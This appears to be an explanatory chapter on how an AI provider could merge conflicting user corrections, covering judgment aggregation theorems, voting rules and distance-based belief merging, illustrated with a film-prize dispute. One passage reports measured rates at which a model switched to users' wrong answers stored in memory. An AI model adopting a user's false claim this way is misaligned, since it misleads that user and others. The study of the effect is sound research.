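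An organization that applies the most senior person's correction to everyone may still see errors when users disagree. Even with an explicit ranking of users, most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested carried out requests less accurately when users disagreed. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 92.4% to 82.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, but by only three points for GLM-5.3.

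Those were instructions, which rank can settle, but rank cannot settle a fact such as which film won a prize. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating seniority as the rule in real systems. They recommend basing authority on a written policy covering matters such as ownership and delegation, and letting users contest the assistant's decisions. For a company's facts, that would mean asking whoever is responsible for the subject. For example, the engineer who maintains a server probably knows its address better than the chief executive does.

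### A test for scope

Claims about a user or their organization can often stay private, while claims about the public world should not change silently for one user. To tell them apart, the handler can imagine a stranger asking the same question. If a different answer could be right for the stranger, the correction can stay private; otherwise, it is a claim about the public world.

| Correction | Could a stranger's right answer differ? | What to do with it |
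|---|---|---|
| "I am allergic to penicillin" | Yes | Save it for this user |
| "We write dates with the year first" | Yes | Save it for the organization |
| "Falcon is our name for the new printer" | Yes | Save it for the organization, as a definition |
| "Our museum is closed on Mondays" | No | Check it and correct the shared answer |
| "The film won only prize A" | No | Send it for shared review |

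Whether to share a correction depends on who needs the answer as well as whom the claim is about. In the museum example, an employee is an excellent source on the opening hours, and visitors need the same answer, so keeping the correction private would waste it. Similarly, if the model gets a public figure's date of birth wrong, a private correction would fix it only in that person's own conversations, and everyone else would still see the wrong date.

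If the system records the internal product name "Falcon" as a definition used at that company, the model can use it in a memo to colleagues and use the official name in a press release. Sharing the name with everyone could reveal an unreleased product and confuse people who use the word for a bird or a rocket. If two departments use the name for different products, each needs its own entry. But "the Falcon is the fastest printer on the market" is a claim about the market rather than a company definition, even if every employee agrees with it.

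A claim's sensitivity does not determine whether it is true for everyone. Someone's date of birth may be confidential, but it is the same no matter who asks. A system therefore needs to record both who may see a claim and whose answers it should change. AIM's labels mainly address sensitivity. Its instructions treat health details and personal preferences as private, and shared events and announcements as public.

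When the system is unsure whether to share a correction, private storage is the safer default for confidentiality. Lum and Zhang's system treats any memory without a valid label as private. *Always-On Agents* (2026) similarly requires a write to shared memory to "narrow or preserve scope, never silently widen it". But if the correction is about the public world, this default quietly gives one user a different version of the facts from everyone else's.

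The system can avoid this by saving the claim as the user's view and telling them when the general answer differs. In the film example, the model would tell the user that, according to its general information, the film won both prizes, and that they had previously said it won only A. Bensal and colleagues tried a simpler version by warning the model in the prompt that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions. The rate at which the model switched to the user's wrong answer fell from 4.3% to 2.4% on science and from 41.0% to 26.5% on moral dilemmas, but accuracy dropped slightly on a separate memory test.

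To find out whether the saved memory changes the answer, the system may have to generate one answer with it and one without it, roughly doubling the computation for that question. The system should also show the user the saved entry. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests of whether models confirm memories they never stored, and a user who claims to have corrected the model before could trigger the same mistake. The notice can also offer to send the correction for review, so the provider can consider it alongside the other ten reports about the film.

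## Voting on each claim separately

The simplest way to settle the eleven reports about the film is to count them. Under majority rule, the model accepts a claim if more than half of the users accept it and denies it if more than half deny it. Every user has equal weight, anyone can check the count, and nobody has to judge between users.

Majority rule also satisfies independence, meaning that the verdict on a claim depends only on what people said about that claim. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, notes that independent rules are easy to calculate and to justify to the public, and suit groups that decide different issues at different times. A provider could count the corrections about prize A in March and those about prize B in June, and the June count would not change the answer about A.

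If users disagree about a single claim, majority rule cannot produce a contradiction. The trouble starts when claims constrain one another.

### Three votes that contradict each other

| Claim | Accept | Deny | Majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won A | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| Won B | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Won both | 3 | 8 | No |

A model that adopted these verdicts would tell people that the film won A, won B, and did not win both. Each of the eleven users sent an internally consistent report, so the contradiction comes entirely from counting votes on each claim separately.

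Courts with several judges have the same problem. In 1986 the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described what Kornhauser later named the doctrinal paradox. In the standard example, a defendant is liable for breach of contract if and only if the contract forbade some action and the defendant did it. One of three judges finds that both conditions hold, another finds only that the contract forbade the action, and the third finds only that the defendant did it. The court therefore votes 2–1 that each condition holds, but also 2–1 that the defendant is not liable.

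*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes the US Supreme Court case *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the questions were whether a confession had been coerced, whether it had affected the outcome of the trial, and whether the trial therefore had to be revised. A majority supported each of the two conditions but not the conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager offered no general remedy for such cases, and *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes them as admitting, "We have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed."

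### Which claims are at risk

In *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009), List shows that majority verdicts can conflict exactly when the claims and their denials include three or more that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. The earlier example of "won A", "won B" and "did not win both" is such a set.

Majorities cannot accept two claims that contradict each other unless at least one user sent an incoherent report, because any two majorities share at least one member. Three majorities need not share a member, so they can accept three claims that cannot all be true. Eight users accept "won A", six accept "won B" and eight accept "did not win both", but nobody accepts all three.

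Users also correct numbers, and replacing votes with the median or average of each number can still give inconsistent results. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's total is the product of their first two figures. The medians are €106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a total of €2,900 billion, but the first two multiply to €2,756 billion. Multiplying the averages of the first two figures gives €3,090 billion, while the average of the experts' totals is about €3,016 billion.

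### The List–Pettit theorem

In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule, whether majority rule or one with a different threshold or formula, can combine four properties that people might want from a vote.

To state the conditions, let Rᵢ be the set of claims user i accepts, where denying a claim counts as accepting its negation. The full list of reports is R = (R₁, …, Rₙ), and F(R) is the set of claims the rule accepts. The table also includes two conditions required for a later theorem.

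| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule handles every combination of coherent, complete reports | F(R) exists whenever every Rᵢ is coherent and complete |
| Collective rationality | The result is always coherent and complete | F(R) is coherent and complete |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who sent which report | F(R) = F(R′) if R′ is a reordering of R |
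| Systematicity | Only the pattern of support for a claim matters, and the same pattern has the same effect for every claim | If p ∈ Rᵢ ⇔ q ∈ R′ᵢ for every i, then p ∈ F(R) ⇔ q ∈ F(R′) |
| Independence | Only the pattern of support for a claim matters, but different claims can have different standards | If p ∈ Rᵢ ⇔ p ∈ R′ᵢ for every i, then p ∈ F(R) ⇔ p ∈ F(R′) |
| Unanimity preservation | If everyone sends the same report, that report is the result | F(S, …, S) = S |

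The List–Pettit theorem uses the first four conditions. It applies if the disputed claims include two basic claims, p and q, and at least one of "p and q", "p or q" and "if p then q". The film example meets this requirement because "won both" means "won A and won B". Majority rule meets all the required conditions except that its results are not always coherent.

An example shows why no other rule succeeds. Suppose four users say that the film won both prizes, three say only A, three say only B and one says neither. The claims "won A", "won B" and "did not win both" then have seven supporters each. Under anonymity only the number of supporters matters, and under systematicity the same number has the same effect for every claim. The rule must therefore accept all three claims or none of them. Accepting all three is contradictory, because the film cannot have won A and B without winning both.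 If the rule accepts none, it must accept their negations to be complete, and this is also contradictory, because the film cannot have won both prizes if it won neither.

The same argument works for any odd number of users, three or more, with suitable group sizes. With an even number, the users can split evenly on "won A". The claim and its negation then have the same support, so the rule must accept both or neither.

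Giving up anonymity does not help much. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees proved that, for the same kinds of claims, the only rules that meet the other three conditions are dictatorships, which always adopt the same user's report.

### When only a dictator is left

Systematicity requires the same standard for a claim and its negation, but a provider might reasonably want more support for "the film won a prize" than for "the film did not win a prize". Independence is a weaker condition that allows this difference. Franz Dietrich and List, and separately Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, proved that for some sets of claims, replacing systematicity with independence still leaves only dictatorships.

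Their theorem assumes at least three users, universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation. The claims must also be linked in two ways:

- **Total blockedness:** every claim or negation leads to every other through a chain of conditional entailments. A claim p conditionally entails q if p implies q with the help of other claims in the set, and those other claims are compatible with p and also with the negation of q.
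- **Even-number negation:** at least one minimal conflict becomes coherent if an even number of its claims are replaced by their negations.

If either link is missing, some rule that is not a dictatorship meets all the conditions.

The film's claims meet the even-number condition, since negating "won A" and "won B" gives a coherent account in which the film won neither. However, the claims are not totally blocked. With "won B" as a helper, "won A" implies "won both", and with "did not win both" as a helper, it implies "did not win B". But once a chain reaches a negation, every further step leads to another negation. For example, "did not win A" implies "did not win both", but no helper that meets the definition leads from there back to "won A".

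This allows a rule that accepts each of the three claims if every user accepts it and denies it otherwise. The result is always coherent, because everyone accepts "won both" exactly when everyone accepts "won A" and everyone accepts "won B". The rule is independent, preserves unanimity and treats all users equally. It fails systematicity, because one user can establish "did not win A" but "won A" needs all eleven. No claim in this dispute has unanimous support, so the rule concludes that the film won neither prize, which no user reported.

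According to Nehama, if each claim can come out either way, the only independent and coherent rules for claims like those about the film are oligarchies. An oligarchy accepts a claim only if every member of a fixed group accepts it. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. Eleven users can form 2,047 such groups. Of these, 1,736 would conclude that the film won neither prize, because they include someone who says it won only A and someone who says it won only B.

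The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the court's claims as an example where independence and unanimity preservation force a dictatorship. The unanimity rule shows that this is a mistake, because the court's claims have the same structure as the film's. *Judgment aggregation* (List and Puppe, 2007) likewise finds that sets of premises and conclusions can allow oligarchies with more than one member.

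### The order of three events

The dictatorship theorem does apply to disputes about chronology. Suppose a town had a fire, a flood and a siege at different times, and three users correct the model about the order of these events.

| User's order | Fire before flood | Flood before siege | Siege before fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, flood, siege | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flood, siege, fire | No | Yes | Yes |
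| Siege, fire, flood | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority verdicts form a cycle in which each event comes before itself. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in votes on ranked alternatives. The unanimity rule also produces a cycle, because it denies all three claims and so puts the flood before the fire, the siege before the flood and the fire before the siege.

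These claims are totally blocked. "Fire before flood" and "siege before fire" together imply "siege before flood", which negates "flood before siege", and similar steps connect all the other claims and negations. The even-number condition also holds, because reversing any two claims in the cycle produces a possible order.

The proof asks which groups of users can get a claim accepted. Call a group winning for a claim if the rule accepts the claim whenever exactly those users accept it. Under independence, this depends only on the group and the claim. All the users together are winning for every claim, because the rule preserves unanimity. List's version of the proof then has five steps:

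1. A group that wins on one claim also wins on any claim that it conditionally entails. Suppose a group wins on "fire before flood". Let its members give the order siege, fire, flood, and let everyone else give flood, siege, fire. The rule must accept "siege before fire", which is unanimous, and "fire before flood", which has the group's support. It must therefore accept "siege before flood", which only the group asserts.
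2. All claims have the same winning groups, since chains of entailment connect every claim to every other.
3. Adding users to a winning group leaves it winning. Keep the reports from step 1, but let the added users say siege, flood, fire. The rule still has to accept "siege before flood", and the enlarged group is now the set of users who assert it.
4. If two groups are winning, so is their overlap. Call the groups G and H. Let users in both say fire, flood, siege, let the rest of G say siege, fire, flood, and let everyone else say flood, siege, fire. G wins on "fire before flood". Everyone in H, and possibly others, accepts "flood before siege", so that claim passes too. The rule must then put the fire before the siege, which only the users in both groups do.
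5. The overlap of all winning groups is therefore winning, and it cannot be empty, because the rule would then accept a claim that everyone denied. Choose a user in this overlap. If some group containing that user did not win, everyone outside it would have to be a winning group, because the rule must accept either a claim or its negation. But every winning group contains the chosen user, so this is impossible. The user wins even when alone, and is a dictator.

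Majority rule fails at step 4. Any six of the eleven users are a winning group, but two groups of six can share just one person, who is not a majority. For the film, the unanimity rule avoids the argument at step 2, because "won A" and "did not win A" can have different winning groups.

### Voting on the premises or the conclusion

To avoid these results, a provider has to give up at least one of the conditions, usually independence. In premise-based voting, the provider counts votes only on the basic claims, called premises, and deduces the rest. For the film, "won A" passes 8–3 and "won B" passes 6–5, so the model concludes that the film won both, although eight of the eleven users deny it. The result is sure to be coherent if the premises are logically independent of one another, and complete if they settle all the other claims.

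As List and Puppe point out, premise-based voting can overrule a unanimous view. Suppose there is also a prize C, and one user says the film won only A and B, another says only A and C, and a third says only B and C. Each prize passes 2–1, so the model concludes that the film won all three, which every user denies. Philippe Mongin proved that for sufficiently rich sets of claims, only dictatorships can both decide each basic claim from the votes on that claim alone and respect unanimity on every claim.

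Whether to overrule the majority on "won both" depends on what evidence users had. If they checked a separate list of winners for each prize and inferred "won both" from those, their votes on it add no information. But some may have seen that the film was missing from a list of films that won both. Premise-based voting ignores that evidence except where it affected their votes on A or B. How often this method gives the right answer depends on how accurate users are about each prize, and the method can also give users a reason to lie.

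In conclusion-based voting, users vote only on whether the film won both prizes, and that claim fails 8–3. The result follows the majority on that question but doesn't settle whether the film won A or whether it won B. If the model's parameters still encode that the film won A and that it won B, storing only the new verdict creates the contradiction that the vote was supposed to avoid.

### Taking the claims in a fixed order

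In sequential voting, the model decides the claims one at a time. If earlier verdicts already settle a claim, the model uses the verdict they imply. Otherwise, it follows the majority. Premise-based voting is a special case in which the premises come first. In the film example, all six orders give coherent answers, but the answers are not all the same.

| Order of the claims | Result |
|---|---|
| Won A, won B, won both | Won both |
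| Won B, won A, won both | Won both |
| Won A, won both, won B | Won only A |
| Won both, won A, won B | Won only A |
| Won B, won both, won A | Won only B |
| Won both, won B, won A | Won only B |

In the third row, for example, "won A" passes and "won both" fails, so the film cannot have won B, although "won B" has a 6–5 majority. Each of the users' three accounts wins under two of the six orders, so whoever chooses the order can choose the answer. List notes that there can be good reasons for an order, as when a court gives constitutional questions priority over ordinary law. For factual corrections, a provider could put the claims with the most direct evidence first, but it would need to set that policy before seeing the votes. If it processed claims in the order complaints arrived, the answer would depend on timing.

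### Requiring more than a majority

A provider can keep independence if it is willing to leave some questions unanswered. Under a supermajority rule, the model accepts a claim or its negation only if support exceeds a threshold higher than one-half. If the largest minimal conflict contains k claims, requiring support above (k − 1)/k guarantees coherence. For the film, k is 3, so support must exceed two-thirds, or at least eight of the eleven users.

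This is again because the groups overlap. If three claims each have eight supporters among eleven users, each claim lacks the support of three users. At most nine users therefore fail to support every claim, so at least two support all three. If the claims conflicted, those two users would have sent incoherent reports.

With this threshold, the model accepts "won A" and "did not win both", each with eight supporters. It leaves B undecided because six users say the film won B and five say it did not. The accepted claims are consistent, but together they imply that the film did not win B. A user who asks about both claims can therefore work out an answer that the model does not give and that only five users reported.

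The threshold also rises with the size of the conflict, and the ring of switches described earlier can produce a minimal conflict of any size. With ten claims in conflict, a claim would need more than 90% support to be accepted, so a tenth of the users could block any claim.

Theorists have shown that if a rule must always accept whatever its accepted claims imply, while keeping the dictatorship theorem's other conditions, the only possible rules are oligarchies for the sets of claims that theorem covers. An oligarchy leaves a question open when its members disagree, whereas the earlier unanimity rule treated disagreement as a denial. If all eleven users were members, the model would leave all three claims about the film open, because the users do not agree on any of them.

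### Restricting the reports

Majority rule also gives coherent verdicts if users' opinions are similar enough. List describes one such condition, unidimensional alignment, in which the users can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who deny it are all on the other. With an odd number of users, the person in the middle belongs to every majority, so the majority verdicts match that person's report, which is coherent.

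The film reports cannot be arranged like this. Only the users who say the film won just B deny A, so they would have to be at one end. Only those who say it won just A deny B, so they would have to be at the other. The users who accept "won both" would then be between two groups that deny it.

If the three users who say "only B" had said "neither" instead, the line would run from "both" through "only A" to "neither". The middle user would say that the film won only A, and the majority votes would match that answer: 8–3 for A, 8–3 against B, and 8–3 against the claim that it won both.

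In the film example, the result can be incoherent only if some users report "both", some "only A" and some "only B". Discarding one of these kinds of report would remove the contradiction, but the discarded reports might be the correct ones. A better approach is to show users one another's sources and let them revise their reports. Discussion sometimes brings opinions closer together, but a provider cannot count on it.

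### How often majorities contradict themselves

Incoherent majorities may be too common for a provider to use majority rule and handle the exceptions by hand. For claims like the film's, if each user independently picks one of the four possible accounts at random, the chance of an incoherent result is about 9% with three users and 22% with eleven, and it approaches 25% as the number of users grows.

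Real opinions are not uniformly random. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) studied a more general model in which users' tendencies can differ and be related, but chance affects each report independently. For a conclusion that depends on a set of premises, they found that the likelihood of the paradox can follow four patterns as the number of users, n, increases.

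| Example | Chance of an incoherent result |
|---|---|
| No possible combination of reports leads to a contradiction | Always zero |
| Each user has a 64% to 70% chance of saying "both", with the rest divided equally | Shrinks exponentially |
| The conclusion restates a single premise, users are evenly divided, and ties count as "yes" for one and "no" for the other | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√n |
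| Each of the four accounts is equally likely | Does not shrink to zero |

Collecting more reports therefore helps only if users' majority opinions are consistent with each other. In the film example, 73% accept A, 55% accept B and 27% accept both. If many more users reported in the same proportions, majorities would almost certainly accept A and accept B but reject the claim that both are true, which is a contradiction.

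It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Liu and Xia noted that few datasets exist, because the classic applications, such as court decisions, are infrequent and sensitive. Their model may also be too optimistic for users who copy the same web page, since those users' mistakes are not independent.

A more sophisticated independent rule might still be coherent nearly all the time, but approximate versions of the theorems limit which rules can do this. Gil Kalai and Elchanan Mossel proved the first such results, for rankings, as Filmus recounts in *Classification aggregation* (2026). Kalai showed in 2002 that an independent rule that treats all the candidates alike and rarely produces a cycle must be close to a dictatorship.

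Nehama proved a similar result for claims like the film's, assuming that every coherent report is equally likely. An independent rule that is nearly always coherent must be close to an oligarchy or to a rule that almost always denies one of the premises. The guarantee weakens with the square of the number of users, so it means little for a model with millions of users.

*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) removed this limitation. Let x and y be the lists of users' votes on A and B, and x ∧ y the list of their votes on "won both". If a rule f satisfies f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y) for nearly all randomly chosen votes, it must nearly always agree with either an oligarchy or a rule that always gives the same answer. The guaranteed level of agreement does not depend on the number of users.

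Alekseev and Filmus, in *Approximate polymorphisms of predicates* (2025), extended the approach to any set of yes-or-no claims. Users must report independently from the same distribution, which need not be uniform, and every coherent report must have some chance of appearing. Under these conditions, any independent rule that is coherent often enough must be close to one that is always coherent.

This is compatible with Liu and Xia's finding that majorities are usually coherent when most users agree. If 70% of users tend to say that the film won both prizes, majority rule nearly always gives that answer, so in practice it is nearly a constant rule. Filmus gives an example of a rule that respects unanimity even though users' reports hardly ever affect its result. It returns the users' answer when they all agree and a fixed answer otherwise, and complete agreement is very rare when there are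 many users.

For the film, an independent rule can therefore be reliably coherent only if it nearly always gives a fixed answer to at least one question or lets every member of some group veto a claim. A reliably coherent rule that does neither must consider the claims together, as premise-based and sequential voting do. Distance-based rules do too, but they compare whole reports and do not need to put any claim first.

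## Merging whole sets of claims

Belief merging chooses a complete, coherent account as a whole, so it never combines separate verdicts that contradict each other. The most common version, distance-based merging, looks for the account closest to what the users reported:

1. List every account that the constraints allow.
2. Measure how far each account is from each user's report.
3. Combine those distances into one score per account.
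4. Keep the account with the best score, or all of the best ones if several tie.

For the film, the constraint allows "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither". The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of claims on which an account and a report differ. "Both" and "only A" agree about prize A but differ on "won B" and "won both", so they are 2 apart. "Both" and "neither" differ on all three claims, so they are 3 apart.

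The simplest way to combine the distances is to add them. If d(w, Rᵢ) is the distance from account w to user i's report, the score of w is D(w) = d(w, R₁) + … + d(w, Rₙ), and the method selects the account with the lowest score.

| Account | Distance to each of 3 "both" reports | Distance to each of 5 "only A" reports | Distance to each of 3 "only B" reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
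| Only A | 2 | 0 | 2 | **12** |
| Only B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

Merging therefore gives "only A", whereas premise-based voting gives "both". The majority verdicts (won A, won B, did not win both) would score 11, but the constraint rules them out. Reversing a verdict raises the score by that verdict's margin, which is 5 votes for A, 1 for B and 5 for "did not win both". Reversing the verdict on B restores coherence with the smallest increase, to a score of 12.

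If the majority verdicts are already coherent, this method leaves them unchanged (*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, 2014).

### Other ways to measure and combine

The drastic distance between an account and a report is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ at all. When every report is complete, the sum of these distances is the number of users whose report differs from the account, so the most common report is selected.

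Other ways to combine the distances include the maximum and leximax. The maximum uses only each account's distance from the report furthest from it. Leximax sorts each account's distances from largest to smallest and compares the lists one position at a time, so the second-largest distance matters only if the largest are equal, and so on.

| Method | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
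| Hamming, sum | 16 | 12 | 16 | 17 | Only A |
| Hamming, maximum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Three-way tie |
| Hamming, leximax | Eight 2s, three 0s | Six 2s, five 0s | Eight 2s, three 0s | Three 3s, eight 1s | Only A |
| Drastic, sum | 8 | 6 | 8 | 11 | Only A |

The drastic distance ignores partial agreement. In a dispute over twenty claims, two users who agree on nineteen are as far apart as two who agree on none. If every report differs slightly from the others, they all tie.

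### Why the answer stays coherent

Merging avoids the impossibility theorems by giving up independence, so the verdict on prize B depends on what users said about other claims. Suppose the five users who reported "only A" had reported "neither". The same six people would say that the film won B, and the same five would deny it. But "only B" would now have the lowest summed Hamming distance, 11 against 12 for "neither", so the model would accept that the film won B.

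Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation*, argue that independence is a bad requirement for linked claims because it rules out looking for the best compromise. In a version of one of their examples, six users agree that a film did not win all five prizes at a festival. Four say that it won the first prize, and five support each of the other prizes. Every claim has a majority, but they cannot all be true. The sensible repair is to drop the claim with the least support, that the film won the first prize.

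Now suppose the same four users say that the film won all five prizes, while the other two say that it won none. The majority verdicts are coherent, so there is no reason to reject the claim that it won the first prize. The sensible answer about that prize therefore differs between the two cases, even though the votes on it are the same.

Once the provider stops treating claims as independent, it cannot settle any of them permanently. A correction about prize A in June can change the March answer about prize B, so the provider has to keep the original reports and merge them again.

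### Counting one disagreement twice

"Only A" wins partly because the calculation counts "won both" as a separate claim. If two users agree that the film won A but disagree about B, they must also disagree about "won both", so the Hamming distance counts their one disagreement twice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins raised this objection in 2012. They proposed counting the smallest number of coherent changes that turn one account into the other. Going from "only A" to "both" would then count as one change.

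For the film, their measure gives the same distances as counting only the two prizes. The distance is 8 for "both", 9 for "only A", 13 for "only B" and 14 for "neither", so the answer changes to "both".

A provider can also give claims different weights. If each prize has a weight of 1 and "won both" has a weight of v, "both" scores 8 + 8v and "only A" scores 9 + 3v. "Both" wins only if v is below 0.2. A low weight makes sense if users inferred "won both" from their beliefs about each prize, and a higher one if they had separate evidence for it.

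Whoever writes the list of claims can therefore affect the result. Everaere and colleagues give an example with four users, each of whom reports a different one of the four accounts. If the provider asks them to vote on "neither", "only B" and "only A", each fails 3–1, which leaves "both" by elimination, although three of the four users deny it. If the provider adds "both" to the list, it also fails 3–1, and the verdicts contradict each other. Merging the four users' accounts of the two prizes gives every account a score of 4, which is correct because the reports favor none of them.

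### What a merging rule should guarantee

Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez proposed nine conditions, or postulates, that any reasonable merging rule should meet. They are known as IC0 to IC8, where IC stands for integrity constraints.

| Postulates | What they protect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IC0, IC1 | Coherence: the result obeys the constraints, and there is a result whenever the constraints can all be met | The result is never "won A, won B, did not win both" |
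| IC2 | Existing agreement: if all the reports can be true together, the result is everything they say | "It won A" and "it won B" give "both" |
| IC3 | Meaning over wording: equivalent reports have the same effect | One message saying "A and B" counts the same as one saying "A. Also B." |
| IC4 | Fairness between two users: the result is compatible with both of their reports or with neither | "Only A" cannot beat "only B" when each has one supporter |
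| IC5, IC6 | Agreement between groups: if the results for two groups overlap, the joint result is exactly the overlap | "Both or only A" from one group and "only A or only B" from another give "only A" |
| IC7, IC8 | Stability: if new constraints leave some of the winning accounts possible, those accounts still win | "Only A" still wins after someone proves that the film did not win B |

Adding distances meets all nine postulates, whether the distance is Hamming or drastic, and so does leximax. Using only the maximum distance violates IC6. Suppose one group is a single user who says "only A", and a second group is the other ten users. The maximum gives "only A" for the first group and a three-way tie for the second. IC6 then requires "only A" for all eleven users, but the maximum gives the same three-way tie.

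Konieczny and Pino Pérez also proved that a rule meets the postulates exactly when it chooses accounts by ranking them. For each collection of reports, the rule ranks all conceivable accounts from most to least plausible, with ties allowed, and chooses the highest-ranked accounts that the constraints permit. The rankings must also meet some conditions, such as treating two conflicting users equally.

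The postulates do not determine which distance to use. Counting three claims gives "only A" and counting two gives "both", yet each method meets all nine postulates. IC3 does not prevent this, because it covers how reports are worded, not which claims are counted. No postulate requires the result to be true.

### Following the majority or splitting the difference

A majority merging rule meets one further postulate, that adding enough copies of one group's reports makes that group's result the overall result. Adding up distances meets this postulate. In the film example, two more reports of "both" would produce a tie with "only A" at 16, and a third would make "both" the winner. The calculation is the same whether or not those three users checked separate sources. Users can also sometimes get a result they prefer by lying, as Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011) show in *The Strategy-Proofness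 Landscape of Merging*.

Arbitration rules, such as leximax, are designed to spread the disagreement evenly so that no user is too far from the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of three friends choosing birthday presents. Two want to give both a book and a dinner, and the third wants to give neither. A majority rule chooses both presents, while an arbitration rule chooses only one, so that each friend is dissatisfied about one thing.

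Leximax works poorly for settling facts, though it is a reasonable way to choose presents. Suppose ten users say that the film won only A and one says that it won only B. "Only A" is 2 away from that one user's answer, while "neither" is 1 away from everyone's. Leximax compares the largest distances first, so it selects "neither", which nobody reported. The result would be the same if a million users said "only A". The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar reason for preferring majority rules, which is that the aim is to find the right answer, not to distribute dissatisfaction fairly.

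Some methods ignore how many users support each claim. They form every group of compatible reports to which no other report can be added without a contradiction, and leave open whatever those groups disagree about. For the film, "both", "only A" and "only B" would all remain possible. *Merging with unknown reliability* (2021) defends this approach for cases where nobody can judge how credible the sources are, since the smallest group might be the most reliable. But for a provider with thousands of reports, a single contrary report would be enough to reopen any question.

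### When several accounts tie

Merging does not always produce a single answer. Suppose one user reports "both", one "only A" and one "only B". Each of those accounts has a summed Hamming distance of 4, and "neither" has 5, so the three reported accounts tie. The drastic distance also ties them, at 2 each, with 3 for "neither".

All three tied accounts have the film winning at least one prize, so the model could still say that the film won A, B or both, and that users disagree about which. If someone asks only about prize A, the model should say that the reports do not settle whether the film won it.

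The model should not summarize a tie by averaging each claim across the tied accounts. "Won A" is true in two of the three accounts, "won B" is true in two, and "won both" is true in one. Rounding these fractions to yes or no gives "won A, won B, did not win both", the same contradiction that merging was meant to prevent. The fractions also aren't probabilities, because accounts tied in distance aren't necessarily equally likely to be true.

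If the model needs a definite answer, someone has to break the tie. Choosing at random is coherent as long as the system chooses once, stores the whole account and uses it for everyone. If it chose again for each question, it might tell one user that the film won only A and another that the film won only B. Looking for more evidence would be better than choosing at random, and a tie is a good reason to ask the users for their sources.

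### Corrections that cover only one fact

Most users who correct a model mention one fact and say nothing about the rest. Basic judgment aggregation requires complete reports, but merging accepts partial ones. The distance from an account w to a partial report is the distance to the nearest complete account that fits the report. If K is the set of all complete accounts that fit, then d(w, K) is the smallest d(w, w′) over all w′ in K.

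If a twelfth user writes "it won B", that report is at distance 0 from "both" and "only B", and at distance 1 from "only A" and "neither". The scores become 16 for "both", 13 for "only A", 16 for "only B" and 18 for "neither". "Only A" still has the lowest score, but if five users sent the same message, its score would rise to 17, and "both" and "only B" would tie for the lowest at 16. The merged result would then include the B win but leave the A win undecided, even though none of the five users had mentioned A.

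The standard definition does not apply the constraints when filling in the gaps. "Only A" is therefore 1 away from "it won B", because changing that one claim is enough even though the resulting combination is incoherent. If the program considered only coherent ways to fill in the gaps, the distance would be 2, and three messages would be enough to defeat "only A". The provider needs to choose one method and use it for every report.

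Merging can also accept a report that breaks the constraints. Suppose a user insists that the film won A, won B and did not win both. This report differs from "both", "only A" and "only B" by one claim each, and from "neither" by two. Merging cannot select the contradictory report itself, but the report still counts more against "neither" than against the other three outcomes.

Reducing every message to yes-or-no answers can lose information. Everaere and colleagues give an example that also works for the film. Two users remember that it won A or B, but not which. A third knows only that it could not have won B without also winning A. If the provider asks whether the film won A, all three will say they don't know. But if their statements are all true, the film must have won A, and merging reaches that conclusion because of IC2. A system that stores only answers to a fixed list of questions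 would miss it.

If the provider uses a fixed list of claims, it should record "yes" when a claim follows from what the user said, "no" when its denial follows, and leave the answer blank otherwise. For example, "it won A" should not count as a vote against "it won B". Everaere and colleagues prove that this is the only policy that meets a few basic conditions, including that learning something compatible with a "yes" never removes it.

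### What to do with the model's existing belief

The model has an answer before anyone corrects it. Suppose its parameters contain the claim that the film won both prizes. There are three ways to include that claim in the calculation.

| How the model's belief counts | Result for the film | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| As one more report | Only A, by 14 to 16 | The model may have learned the belief from the same web pages the users read |
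| As a constraint | Both | No number of reports could ever correct it |
| Not at all | Only A, by 12 to 16 | Users who think the model is right rarely write in to say so |

Treating the model's current belief as a constraint on the merge defeats the purpose of accepting corrections. Ignoring that belief causes trouble when few users send corrections. If a million people accept an answer and one sends a mistaken correction, that correction is the only report, so the merge adopts it. Counting the model's belief as one report would produce a tie, which is at least a reason to check.

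The belief could also count as more than one report. In the film example, it would tie with "only A" if counted as two reports and win if counted as three. The right number depends on how reliable the model is on such questions compared with the people who correct it.

Belief revision, the theory of how one agent takes in new information, would treat the same corrections differently. It assumes that new information is completely reliable, so the agent always accepts it, changing its old beliefs only as much as necessary. If the model revised its beliefs after each of the eleven reports, it would finish with whichever account arrived last. This is last-write-wins with a coherence check, and it is just as arbitrary as plain last-write-wins when users disagree about a fact that does not change.

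Revision is a special case of merging in which the old beliefs are the only report and the new information is a constraint. This suggests combining the two by treating claims that the provider has verified as constraints and everything else, including the model's own belief, as reports.

For example, suppose the organizers of prize B confirm that the film won it. Only "both" and "only B" remain possible, and they tie at 16 without the model's own belief. If the provider counts only the two prizes, "both" wins with 8, against 13 for "only B".

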